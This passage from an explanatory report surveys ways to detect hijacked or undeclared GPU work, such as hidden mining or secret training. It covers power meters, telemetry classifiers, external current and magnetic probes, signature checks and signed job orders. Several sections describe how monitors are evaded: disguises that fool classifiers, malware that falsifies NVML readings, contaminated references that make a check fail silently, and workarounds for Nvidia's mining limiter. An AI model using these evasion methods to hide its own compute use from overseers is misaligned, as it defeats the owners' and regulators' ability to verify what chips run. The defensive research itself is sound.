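capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

More declared work can conceal more hidden work, but it leaves less capacity to run it. These two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, and β then reaches its worst-case value of 1.16. This means the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses the faster format.

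The worst case assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible on a real chip, so Kimpson and colleagues carried out an attack. An honest run processed data that took a lot of energy, then left the chip idle. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden work. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, the cheating run hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the alarm threshold. This is a little over half of the 72% that the formula allows at that level of declared work.

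### Narrowing the range

A verifier with more information can reduce β. In the table below, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the formula to declared work at 60% of capacity, which matches the 64-chip example if busy chips run at peak speed.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β | Declared work at which it occurs | β at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
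| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 42% | 0.80 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 83% | 0.32 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 96% | 0.06 |
| The chip isn't cold and already has data loaded | 0.059 | 97% | 0.05 |

The intruder in the example uses 25% of capacity, or 0.25 on this scale. A power meter can't rule out that much hidden work in the first two rows. It can in the third, but only because the verifier assumes the hidden work is a particular kind of AI computation. Cryptocurrency mining might not fit that assumption.

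Training a large model would probably use 16-bit numbers. If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work does too, the worst-case β at 34% declared use falls from 1.16 to 0.66. At 60% declared use, it is about 0.40, which is still more than the intruder needs.

Real jobs rarely run at peak speed. If the staff's and the intruder's jobs both ran at 40% of peak speed, the staff would use 24% of capacity and the intruder 10%, and the first row's β would be about 0.77. The actual attack hid 41% of capacity at a similar level of declared work, about four times what this intruder would need to hide.

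Even rerunning the declared work depends on verifiers checking the chip's clock speed independently, which they can't yet do. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without this check, β would remain at about 1.

### Why most hijackers have less room

Most hijackers control much less than the operator in this model. That operator saves energy by choosing data that takes less energy to process for the declared work. A hijacker can't do the same to the staff's jobs, because replacing their data with zeros would ruin the results and someone would complain. The owner can also rerun old jobs on the same chips to learn how much energy those jobs normally use.

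Kimpson and colleagues assume that running work again gives its energy use to within 0.05 picojoules per operation, and they estimate that meter error alone would leave an uncertainty of 8.5 watts in overhead. If the owner knew the energy use of the staff's work that precisely, and direct measurement narrowed the uncertainty in overhead to 8.5 watts, the formula would give a β of about 0.11 with staff work at 60% of capacity. The intruder's 0.25 would then be too large to hide, even without any assumption about the kind of work being done. This extrapolates from their model, and nobody has tested it against a hijacking.

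The owner can also check when a chip uses power. Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy over a period, because their adversary can shape power use from moment to moment. They note that a schedule fixed in advance would restrict the adversary's ability to do this. Using the earlier figures for the H100, a chip that draws about 600 watts instead of 72.5 when it has no scheduled job is easy to spot, even if its total energy use for the week looks plausible.

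A host-level intruder has some of the dishonest operator's advantages, such as the ability to change clock speeds and falsify the host's own energy readings. An administrator-level intruder could also alter the records of normal energy use or of the jobs due to run. An account-level intruder can do none of this but doesn't need to, because the scheduler lists the intruder's jobs and the owner expects them to use energy.

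The A100 results may not fully apply to a whole cluster. Kimpson and colleagues tested one model of GPU, one chip at a time, and read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter. An external meter on a server would also measure the energy used by fans and ordinary processors and lost in the power supply, which would add to the uncertainty. They haven't determined how the limit changes when many chips share power and cooling and an intruder can choose how to divide the work among them.

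## Telling what kind of work a chip is doing

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a meter that records only total energy can miss a lot of hidden work. Readings taken every second or faster also show how a chip's activity rises and falls, and the pattern differs between training a model, running one and mining cryptocurrency. A workload classifier, a program that learns to recognise these patterns, could warn the owner of a training cluster that someone was mining on it, but not that someone was training a model without permission.

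### Why the traces differ

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the model. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, it adjusts the parameters, then starts again with the next batch.

Training adds a backward pass to the forward pass used in inference, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, therefore put the energy use of training at three times that of inference for the same amount of text. Training also has a distinctive pattern over time. Power use dips briefly during the optimizer update because the chip is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory instead of calculating. Chips that train a model together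 also have to exchange results, which causes repeated bursts of traffic between them.

Inference varies more than training. A language model does a lot of arithmetic at once when it reads a long prompt, but it spends more of its time fetching data from memory when it writes a reply. Mining usually repeats one calculation without a break, so it has neither the cycle of training nor the uneven flow of users' requests.

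No single number separates these kinds of work reliably. Rahman and Tajdari tested one common measure, arithmetic operations per byte of memory traffic, on 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. About 35% fell within the range for training. *Minos* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about power. On an AMD MI300X, a Llama language model answering prompts caused power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program stayed near idle power most of the time, with occasional large spikes. An average or a peak would hide that difference, so a classifier needs the whole pattern of power use over time.

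### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier from readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide through NVML, the company's management library. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host. None of these reveals the model or its data, so a cloud provider could collect them without seeing a customer's trade secrets.

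The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included scientific calculations, video processing, idle GPUs and 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. The classifier works like this:

1. It cuts each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds.
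2. For each window, it calculates 166 features, such as the average power, how much the power varied and how regularly the variation repeated.
3. It passes the features to 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples.
4. The trees vote on whether the window shows training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't learned from. It identified 98.9% of training and mislabelled 3.06% of other work as training.

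The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, it was more than 99% accurate, whichever model was left out of training. However, a classifier trained on only one consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so an owner couldn't safely develop one on a desktop computer and move it to a cluster.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried for five rounds to defeat their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round. Some early disguises evaded the original version almost every time. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. But a real evader might invent a new disguise, so they also retrained the classifier with one family left out at a time and measured how much of that family it detected.

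| Type of disguise | Detected when new to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 80–100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 87–100% |
| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The disguised training that was hardest to detect adjusted only a small part of a model and was mixed with a lot of inference. The inference leaves less time for training.

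The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server, all made by Nvidia. They also didn't include an inference service handling requests from many users at once, which is the main work of many AI chips.

### A probe outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from outside the GPU by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, and they recorded its signal about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time.

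The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. They recorded 17 language models running inference and three kinds of training, 10 times per task for each model. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first decides whether the work is AI, and if so, whether it is training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second, so the probe's full speed was mostly unnecessary.

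Training is easiest to recognise from outside by its optimizer update. The update is quieter than the rest of the training step, and its power use fluctuates at lower frequencies.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all 17 models. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which was similar to the one Rahman and Tajdari found hardest. The optimizer update took up about 1% of each recording, too little to affect features calculated over the full five seconds.

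They added a rule that searches each recording for the brief dip in power, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on one set of ordinary recordings, but it caused some on others. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which they give speeds.

These results come from a single H200 that ran one workload at a time in a continuous loop. The inference recordings cover models processing input text but not generating output, so they leave out much of what a chatbot does.

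### Who can falsify the readings

Like usage counters, these on-chip readings pass through the host, where an intruder may be able to change them. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes mining malware that already does this. It gets in through exposed Ray software and installs an altered copy of NVIDIA's NVML library to hide its GPU use. A classifier that got its readings from the altered library would receive false data.

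Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on trustworthy readings. They call for three protections:

- a way of reading the counters that software on the host can't tamper with
- a signature on each reading, with a safeguard against replaying old ones
- secure boot for the monitoring software, so that nobody can replace the classifier with one that approves everything

An intruder who has only broken into an account is in a weaker position. Rahman and Tajdari consider one evader who is a cloud customer and controls their own programs but not the host's operating system. Someone with a stolen password usually has the same limits, so ordinary NVML readings are still useful for detecting the use of stolen accounts, even without new hardware.

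An intruder on the host can falsify an outside probe's measurements only by changing the chip's work. But a computer has to store and analyse the recordings, and an intruder with administrator access to it could delete them or turn off the alarm. Gargiulo and Kulp say that the probe's output would need its own protection against tampering. They also think a regulator using probes would probably need a continuous presence on site. An honest owner already has one, though fitting probes to 64 GPUs would take some work.

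A cheap power meter can detect activity that GPU readings don't show. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared its readings with NVML's for 49 workloads. Several disguises kept the CPU busy, and NVML doesn't measure the CPU's power use. During those workloads, the computer drew 180–230 watts on top of the GPU's own power, compared with 68–80 watts during undisguised AI and scientific work. The same comparison might catch malware like SANSAR, because a server whose GPUs appear idle shouldn't be drawing thousands of watts.

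### Recognising mining

Researchers used hardware readings to look for hijackers before they used them to look for secret AI training. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on a processor's performance counters. They predicted that miners who limited their work might escape detection but would earn less. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes a detector that uses Nvidia's management readings. Its tests used ordinary mining programs that criminals favour, not live malware, some of which pauses when the user opens the Windows Task Manager. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the detector would catch a miner that is trying to hide.

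The 36 mining runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data don't settle the matter either. Their main test only distinguishes training from everything else, so a mining run counts as correctly classified if it is labeled "not training". They give no separate detection rate for mining, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no mining runs.

One study seems to show a very clear difference between training and mining, but its evidence is weak. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, November 2026) compared six workloads on Nvidia L40S GPUs for five minutes each. The "training" workload drew 349 watts and kept the processor 99.7% busy. The stand-in for a miner drew 87 watts, and the processor's reported use was 0% even though its clock was running fast. Benda and colleagues consider this combination characteristic of mining.

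However, both programs only imitated real workloads. The "training" program repeatedly multiplied large grids of numbers, and the stand-in miner used the same multiplication code with different scheduling. A miner that barely used the processor would earn very little. Lei and colleagues' nearly idle L40S drew about 110 watts, so the stand-in may have been closer to an idle program than to a miner.

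Measurements of a real miner look quite different. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2026, has miners multiply grids of integers, the kind of arithmetic that AI also relies on. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, recorded what Pearl mining does to a GPU and compared it with what language-model inference at a similar scale would be expected to do:

| Reading | Pearl mining, measured | Inference, expected |
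|---|---|---|
| Processor use | 95–100% | Periodic dips |
| Memory in use | 2.7–3.7 GB | 16–40 GB |
| Share of memory bandwidth in use | Below 30% | 60–80% |

An owner who monitored only how busy the processor was might mistake Pearl mining for AI work, but memory readings should distinguish the two. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings include repeated multiplication of 8-bit integers, which is close to what a Pearl miner does, so their classifier might detect mining too.

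The difference between readings from mining and inference may not last. Pearl's method comes from *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026), which intends companies to earn coins from multiplications that their AI training and inference already require. *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the cloud company Together AI already does this with a model it offers to customers. Most miners don't. Basu found no sign of inference code in the most widely used mining program, and estimates that adding inference would slow mining by 10–30%. A hijacker who accepted that slowdown could mine while running a real model, and the readings would mostly look like inference.

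### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold GPUs designed to recognise a particular kind of work. In February 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the software drivers for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining calculation and cut mining speed by about 50%.

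TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes a company spokesman who said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. But the next month Nvidia itself released and then withdrew a test driver that lacked the full limiter. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* reports that the company said the driver had inadvertently included code meant for internal development.

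Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards, and miners kept finding ways around it. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said its software could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports that the company also recovered 90% of the mining speed on cards with a later version of the limiter.

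Some miners could get around the limiter without breaking it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) explains that many other coins ran at full speed, and that miners could use a card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and another coin together. Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. When PC Gamer tested a card on a closely related coin, the driver without the limiter increased the card's speed from 75 to 103 million calculations a second. The limiter had therefore reduced the card's speed by about 27% with that mining program, not by half.

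The limiter had a harder job than a hijacking detector would have. Card owners could install any software they liked and had a financial reason to defeat the limiter, while an owner who fears hijacking wants the detector to work. The limiter also slowed the card automatically, so miners could try one trick after another and see at once which worked. A detector that quietly alerts the owner doesn't give an intruder that feedback. But switching coins would be just as much of a problem for a detector, because one that recognises only one mining calculation will miss the others.

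### Permitted and stolen work of the same kind

If the staff in the 64-chip example only train models, a classifier has a good chance of revealing an intruder who mines cryptocurrency, because those chips shouldn't spend long periods busy with non-AI work. ROME's mining on training servers was this kind of hijacking. But if the intruder trains a model, even a classifier that never made a mistake would label all 3,840 stolen chip-hours as training, which gives the owner no reason to investigate.

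What stands out therefore depends on what the owner normally does. The table assumes that the intruder doesn't disguise the work.

| Owner's usual work | Stolen mining | Stolen inference | Stolen training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Stands out | Stands out | Looks normal |
| Inference only | Stands out | Looks normal | Stands out |
| Training and inference | Stands out | Looks normal | Looks normal |
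| AI and scientific computing | May look normal | Looks normal | Looks normal |

In the last row, even mining may go undetected, because both classifiers put all non-AI work into one category. A detector trained only on the owner's declared jobs might make finer distinctions.

Hijackers would also need different disguises from the ones researchers have tested. In both studies, researchers disguised training as other work because they were concerned about developers hiding training from a regulator. A hijacker mining cryptocurrency on a training cluster would want to make the mining look like training. Neither study tested that disguise, so their detection rates for disguised work don't apply to it.

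The classifier is most useful when the intruder runs a different kind of work from the owner's. That is likely if the intruder wants quick money from cryptocurrency mining, but much less likely if they broke into an AI company because the company had the right chips and software for training.

### False alarms on 64 chips

Suppose instead that the owner uses the 64 chips only for inference and wants to know if anyone trains a model on them. If the classifier judges each chip every 30 seconds, it makes 2,880 judgements per chip a day, or 184,320 in total. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their error rates per 30-second window, not per run, so their false-positive rate of 3.06% would give the owner about 5,640 false alarms a day, or one every 15 seconds. If the windows overlapped as they did in the study, there would be twice as many false alarms.

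The real number could be much lower, because in a separate test the classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when it had learned from the same GPU models. The number could also be higher, because the study didn't include busy services with many users. The owner would have to measure the rate on the cluster's own work.

For a training cluster, the relevant mistake is failing to recognise genuine training, which the classifier did in 1.1% of training windows. If the staff's training kept the 64 chips busy 60% of the time, the classifier would mistake about 1,220 training windows a day for some other use of the chips.

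The owner can reduce false alarms by grouping the windows in threes and raising an alarm only when the classifier labels all three as training. If errors occur independently, the chance of a false alarm in each group is 0.0306<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 35,000. The 184,320 daily windows make 61,440 groups, so the owner would expect fewer than two false alarms a day. The classifier would still flag about 97% (0.989<sup>3</sup>) of the groups that were training.

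But errors probably aren't independent. A program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next, and may be misclassified for as long as it runs. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest this happens. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and at most 99.0% with longer windows of up to two minutes. If most errors were brief and random, longer windows should have removed more of them.

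Grouping still helps in that case, because the owner can investigate each job once instead of each window. Suppose the cluster runs 100 equally long jobs a day and the classifier misclassifies three of them from start to finish. That produces about 5,530 suspicious windows but only three jobs to check. If those three jobs run every day, the owner can mark them as known exceptions, although an intruder who knew about an exception might imitate it.

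The owner has time to wait before raising an alarm. The intruder in the example uses each chip for 60 hours, or 7,200 windows, so a half-hour wait would take up less than 1% of that time. The classifier also produces a probability, so the owner could require more certainty before flagging a window, but would then miss more training.

A theft this large would show up even in the daily total. If the intruder's training took 25% of the inference cluster's capacity, the classifier would flag about 45,600 windows of it a day, along with about 4,200 windows of other work. The owner would see nearly 50,000 flags instead of the usual 5,640. An hour of stolen training on one chip would add only about 119 flags, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. But those flags would all come from the same chip within an hour, so the owner could find them by looking at each chip separately.

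## Comparing a chip's activity with its declared work

A workload classifier learns from examples of misuse, so it can miss kinds that the examples don't include. A signature check learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. On a chip with a narrow, predictable job, this check could detect many kinds of hijacked use, but not use that resembles the owner's work.

### Recording permitted work

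*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes the method for governments that don't trust each other. It would work like this:

1. The operator runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector examines the code to confirm what is running.
2. The inspector records outward signs of the chips' activity, such as power use and network traffic. These recordings are the reference.
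3. The inspector gives up access to the code but keeps monitoring the chips.
4. If later readings depart from the reference, the inspector can ask to see the code again.

Hidden training can fool a classifier by looking unlike training, but to pass a signature check it has to look like one of the recorded workloads, which leaves a cheater fewer ways to disguise it. An owner worried about hijacking could make the recordings without an inspector.

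### A test on one GPU

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one Nvidia H200. A probe on the GPU's power cables measured the supply current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work was idle time and two phases of language model inference: prefill, when the model reads a prompt, and decode, when it writes the reply. The model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

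Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each. The features describe the shape of the signal, such as how quickly it fluctuates, but not its overall strength.

An isolation forest, a collection of 500 random decision trees, was then trained only on windows of declared work. Each tree splits the windows at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, then keeps splitting the resulting groups the same way. A window unlike the others usually ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The forest converts each window's average number of splits across the trees into a score, which is higher for more unusual windows.

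The verifier still has to choose a threshold above which activity counts as too unusual. Kimpson set it using separate recordings of decode and idle time, so that 5% of the windows in those recordings scored above it. The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

Kimpson tested the monitor by disguising training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference as a second program, disturbing its timing in two ways, and running it under a lower power limit. The monitor flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference and at least 99.9% of windows under each of the other disguises, although the forest had been built without any examples of training.

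On the test day, training alternated with inference in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the median delay of 3.0 seconds is based on the other 141.

### How many false alarms

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the chip was idle. Less than half an hour of that time was decode, and none was prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but the test was so short that the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 6.3 an hour, compared with 0.6 an hour for idle time.

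Suppose the owner in the 64-chip example uses the chips only for inference, and they are busy 60% of the time. At the rates Kimpson measured, the owner would get about 74 false alarms a day, all from idle chips. At the upper bounds on those rates, the owner would get about 6,200.

The owner could narrow this range by running the monitor on work known to be legitimate. If none of the 64 chips raised a false alarm in three days, the upper bound would fall to about one false alarm a day for the whole cluster.

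### Loud and silent failure

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson changed what each group contained to see how the check would fail.

| Forest learns from | Threshold set with | Training alongside inference | Alarms when the chip is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% flagged | One in 8.35 hours |
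| Decode | Decode | 100% flagged | On 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% flagged | None |

When idle time is missing from both parts, the check raises an alarm almost constantly while the chip is idle, so the verifier soon realises that something is wrong with the reference.

If the recordings used to train the forest contain no idle time but those used to set the threshold do, the monitor misses all 188 episodes of hidden training. A forest trained only on decode gives idle windows high scores because they differ from its training data, and those scores push the threshold above the scores for hidden training. The monitor then raises no alarms, so it appears to be working.

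The check also fails silently if the reference recordings include training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the check missed every window of the best-hidden training run.

A verifier can check for silent failure by running some training on purpose. When idle recordings had raised the monitor's threshold, it flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, so this test would expose the failure. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so the test would not reveal that it missed the disguised run. Kimpson therefore recommends test jobs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work might.

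### An intruder in the reference

An honest owner has no reason to contaminate the reference, but an intruder who is already using the chips could contaminate it without knowing about the recording. In the 64-chip example, the intruder is using the chips for 62.5% of the time that the staff leave free. If the owner recorded the chips whenever the staff had no jobs and labelled the result "idle", most of the recording would be of the intruder's work. Kimpson's monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run when training made up only 5% of the threshold recordings.

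Benda and colleagues encountered a non-malicious version of this problem on a shared university cluster. Some of their early recordings of an "idle" GPU showed 99% utilisation because other users' jobs were running on it. They solved this by reserving the GPU for one program at a time, but an intruder who controlled the host might be able to bypass the reservation.

A safer approach would be to disconnect a server from the network, reinstall its software and run known requests on it. The owner would need to do this on several days. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single decode run wrongly flagged an average of 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. The study also used only one GPU, so it doesn't show whether a reference from one chip would work on another. If it doesn't, the owner would have to record all 64 chips.

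The owner should keep the reference on a separate system. An intruder with administrator access who could edit it might add recordings of the stolen work, and a minute or two might be enough.

### Mining on an inference chip

If the reference is clean and the chips run only one inference service, a signature check would probably reveal mining. Kimpson didn't record any mining, but the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that other non-AI programs ran. Some of these programs were limited by arithmetic and some by memory.

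Mining also produces a distinctive magnetic signal that can be detected outside the computer. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 14 models of consumer GPU with a magnetic sensor that costs about $3. Mining gives a GPU batches of similar calculations at a steady rate, so the signal repeats hundreds or thousands of times a second. This signal was absent when they trained a neural network. Their detector caught an average of 98.6% of mining recordings, and on each GPU it mislabelled fewer than 0.7% of other recordings as mining.

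Detection fell below 50% when a demanding program took up most of the GPU alongside the miner. The intruder in the 64-chip example works only when the chips are otherwise idle, so the owner's jobs wouldn't mask the signal this way.

Xiao and colleagues trained their detector on examples of mining. In *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used only the magnetic signals of legitimate programs, as a signature check does. They argue that legitimate programs have more stable patterns than mining malware, which changes too much for examples of it to be a reliable guide. They report that this approach improved average accuracy on changing miners by 25.5% on Nvidia GPUs and 17.8% on AMD ones.

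### Training on an inference chip

Secretly training a model on a chip declared for inference is the form of hijacking closest to what Kimpson's experiment tested. A stolen account wouldn't help an intruder evade a signature check, because the check examines the chip's work regardless of who submitted it.

But the margin was small. The best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629, and Kimpson estimates that setting the threshold from different recordings could have raised it to 0.641. The study also left out the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which is diluting training with inference.

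An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI programs had overlapping scores, so the owner couldn't tell from a score which had run. An engineer testing a new program might set off the same alarm, so the owner would have to find out what was running before concluding that someone had broken in.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every GPU would be expensive for a large owner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead simulates a single meter on a data centre's power supply. Dips in power use about once a second would suggest training, because chips training a model together pause to exchange results, while ordinary inference has no such regular pattern.

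The training rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues divided the readings into 16-second frames and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. Their program then looked for a strong signal that continued from frame to frame without large jumps in frequency.

Using five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

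Of the eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, the most effective was varying the amount of work in each training step, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of runs that used this disguise. In a small experiment, training with the disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

If an owner runs only inference, such a meter could reveal an intruder training one model across many chips. It would probably miss an intruder who trained a separate small model on each chip, because the jobs wouldn't be synchronized. The rhythm from a single chip is also faint, changing an A100's power use by only about 0.4%.

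Some legitimate inference could cause false alarms, particularly jobs that process large batches in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre.

### Replacing one inference job with another

An intruder who runs inference on a chip declared for inference is much harder to detect. Kimpson's study doesn't show whether a signature check could detect this, because all the inference in the study used the same small model.

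If the intruder runs a different model, the chip's power use may reveal this. Most chatbots are built on transformers, and *Energon* (2025) found that larger transformers used more power on a consumer GPU. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the Energon attack can identify a transformer's family and main design settings from power and temperature. Another attack, Veiled Pathways, uses the data traffic between the GPU and its host to identify which language model is running.

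These attacks let a spy learn about someone else's model, but a chip's owner might use the same differences to notice an intruder's model. Nvidia responded to Energon by recommending that operators disable telemetry when they divide a GPU between users or use confidential computing. That protects honest customers but could also deprive the owner of evidence, although a probe outside the chip would still work.

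Such differences may not be enough for a signature check. Kimpson's features don't depend on signal strength, so they would miss a model that differed only in how much power it used. The check also has to tolerate changes in the owner's service. A chatbot might receive short questions in the morning and long documents in the afternoon, and the number of users may vary. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged all prefill, even though the model was the same.

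The owner could prevent these false alarms by recording the service under many conditions. But this would widen the range of permitted signals, so the intruder's model would be more likely to produce signals within it.

An intruder can also use the owner's model, for example with a stolen key to the service. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a model's signature is likely to be much the same whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. If the owner serves a model that anyone can download, an intruder on the host could also run another copy, which would probably produce a similar signature.

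In the 64-chip example, the reference would cover both inference and idle time, so even a perfect signature check would raise no alarm during this intruder's 3,840 chip-hours.

### Chips with no fixed job

Signature checks, like lists of approved programs, are a poor fit for a research cluster because its code changes constantly. Kimpson suggests that an international agreement could require operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is a breach. A company could require the same of its researchers, but it would slow them down.

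Suppose 20 researchers produce 2,000 program versions in 10 days, and one in 20 alters the chip's activity enough to need a new recording. If each of those 100 recordings needed four 14-minute sessions, they would take about 93 chip-hours in total, or 0.6% of the cluster's capacity. The delay would be a bigger problem than the computing time, because the sessions should be on different days and the researcher might have moved on to another version before the last one.

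The owner could instead include a range of training jobs in the reference and accept anything similar. In Kimpson's contamination experiment, when training made up 7% of the windows that the forest learned from, the check accepted all of a separate run that adjusted the whole model. It still flagged every window of a run that used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters. This suggests that the check might flag an intruder who uses a training method that the staff never use, but would miss one who uses a familiar method.

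The data-centre meter has a similar weakness, because it would detect the staff's training as well as the intruder's. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy readings would be needed to work out which run a rhythm belongs to and how large the run is. But in their study of power meters, they found that those readings give only a loose limit on the amount of hidden work.

An owner with both kinds of work could keep them on separate chips. If 48 of the 64 chips ran only a fixed inference service, a signature check could protect them against mining and training, leaving the intruder only the 16 research chips. If staff used those 16 chips 60% of the time, the intruder could take at most 1,536 idle chip-hours in 10 days, or 40% of the theft in the original example. But researchers could no longer use the other 48 chips when the service was quiet.

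## Tying each job to an authorised user

A signature check can't detect an intruder whose jobs resemble the staff's. To detect one, the owner needs evidence that an authorised user requested the job, and the user has to supply that evidence before the job starts.

### What the guarantee requires

A workload-level guarantee needs six things:

- The user proves their identity with a private key that can't leave a separate device, such as a security key or smart card. An intruder can copy a password or a key file from a host computer, but not this key.
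- The user signs a job order, a digital message that names the program, the chips, a limit on chip-hours and an expiry time.
- A gate in or beside the chip blocks any work that has no valid, unused order, or at least records it.
- Counters charge every busy chip-hour to an order, so any hour without one stands out.
- Checks continue while the job runs, in case an intruder replaces the approved program after it starts.
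- Alarms reach someone by a route the intruder doesn't control.

These requirements depend on one another. Without a gate, a host-level intruder could ignore job orders, and without security keys, anyone with a stolen password could produce a valid one. Engineers have built versions of most of these parts, but nobody appears to have combined them all on a data-centre GPU.

### One job, step by step

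Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on eight of the 64 chips for 12 hours, or 96 chip-hours. The process might work like this:

1. The scheduler reserves eight chips, and the gate on each one generates a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The researcher's computer prepares an order. It contains the hashes of the program and dataset, the eight chips' IDs and random numbers, a limit of 96 chip-hours and an expiry time 24 hours away.
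3. The security key shows the main terms on its own small screen. The researcher checks them and presses a button, and the key signs the order.
4. A separate approval server checks that the researcher may use this much computing time, and adds a second signature.
5. The host passes the order and the program to the gates. Each gate checks both signatures, the chip ID, the random number, the expiry time and the hashes. It marks the number as used, then lets the job start.
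6. As the job runs, each gate charges the busy time to the order and checks that the chip is still running the approved program. It stops the job after 12 hours.
7. Each gate signs a receipt for the hours used and sends it to a log outside the cluster. The eight receipts should add up to no more than 96 chip-hours.

The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old job order, just as a random number prevents reuse of the chip licences in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A job order permits only one job, whereas a chip licence covers any work up to its allowance.

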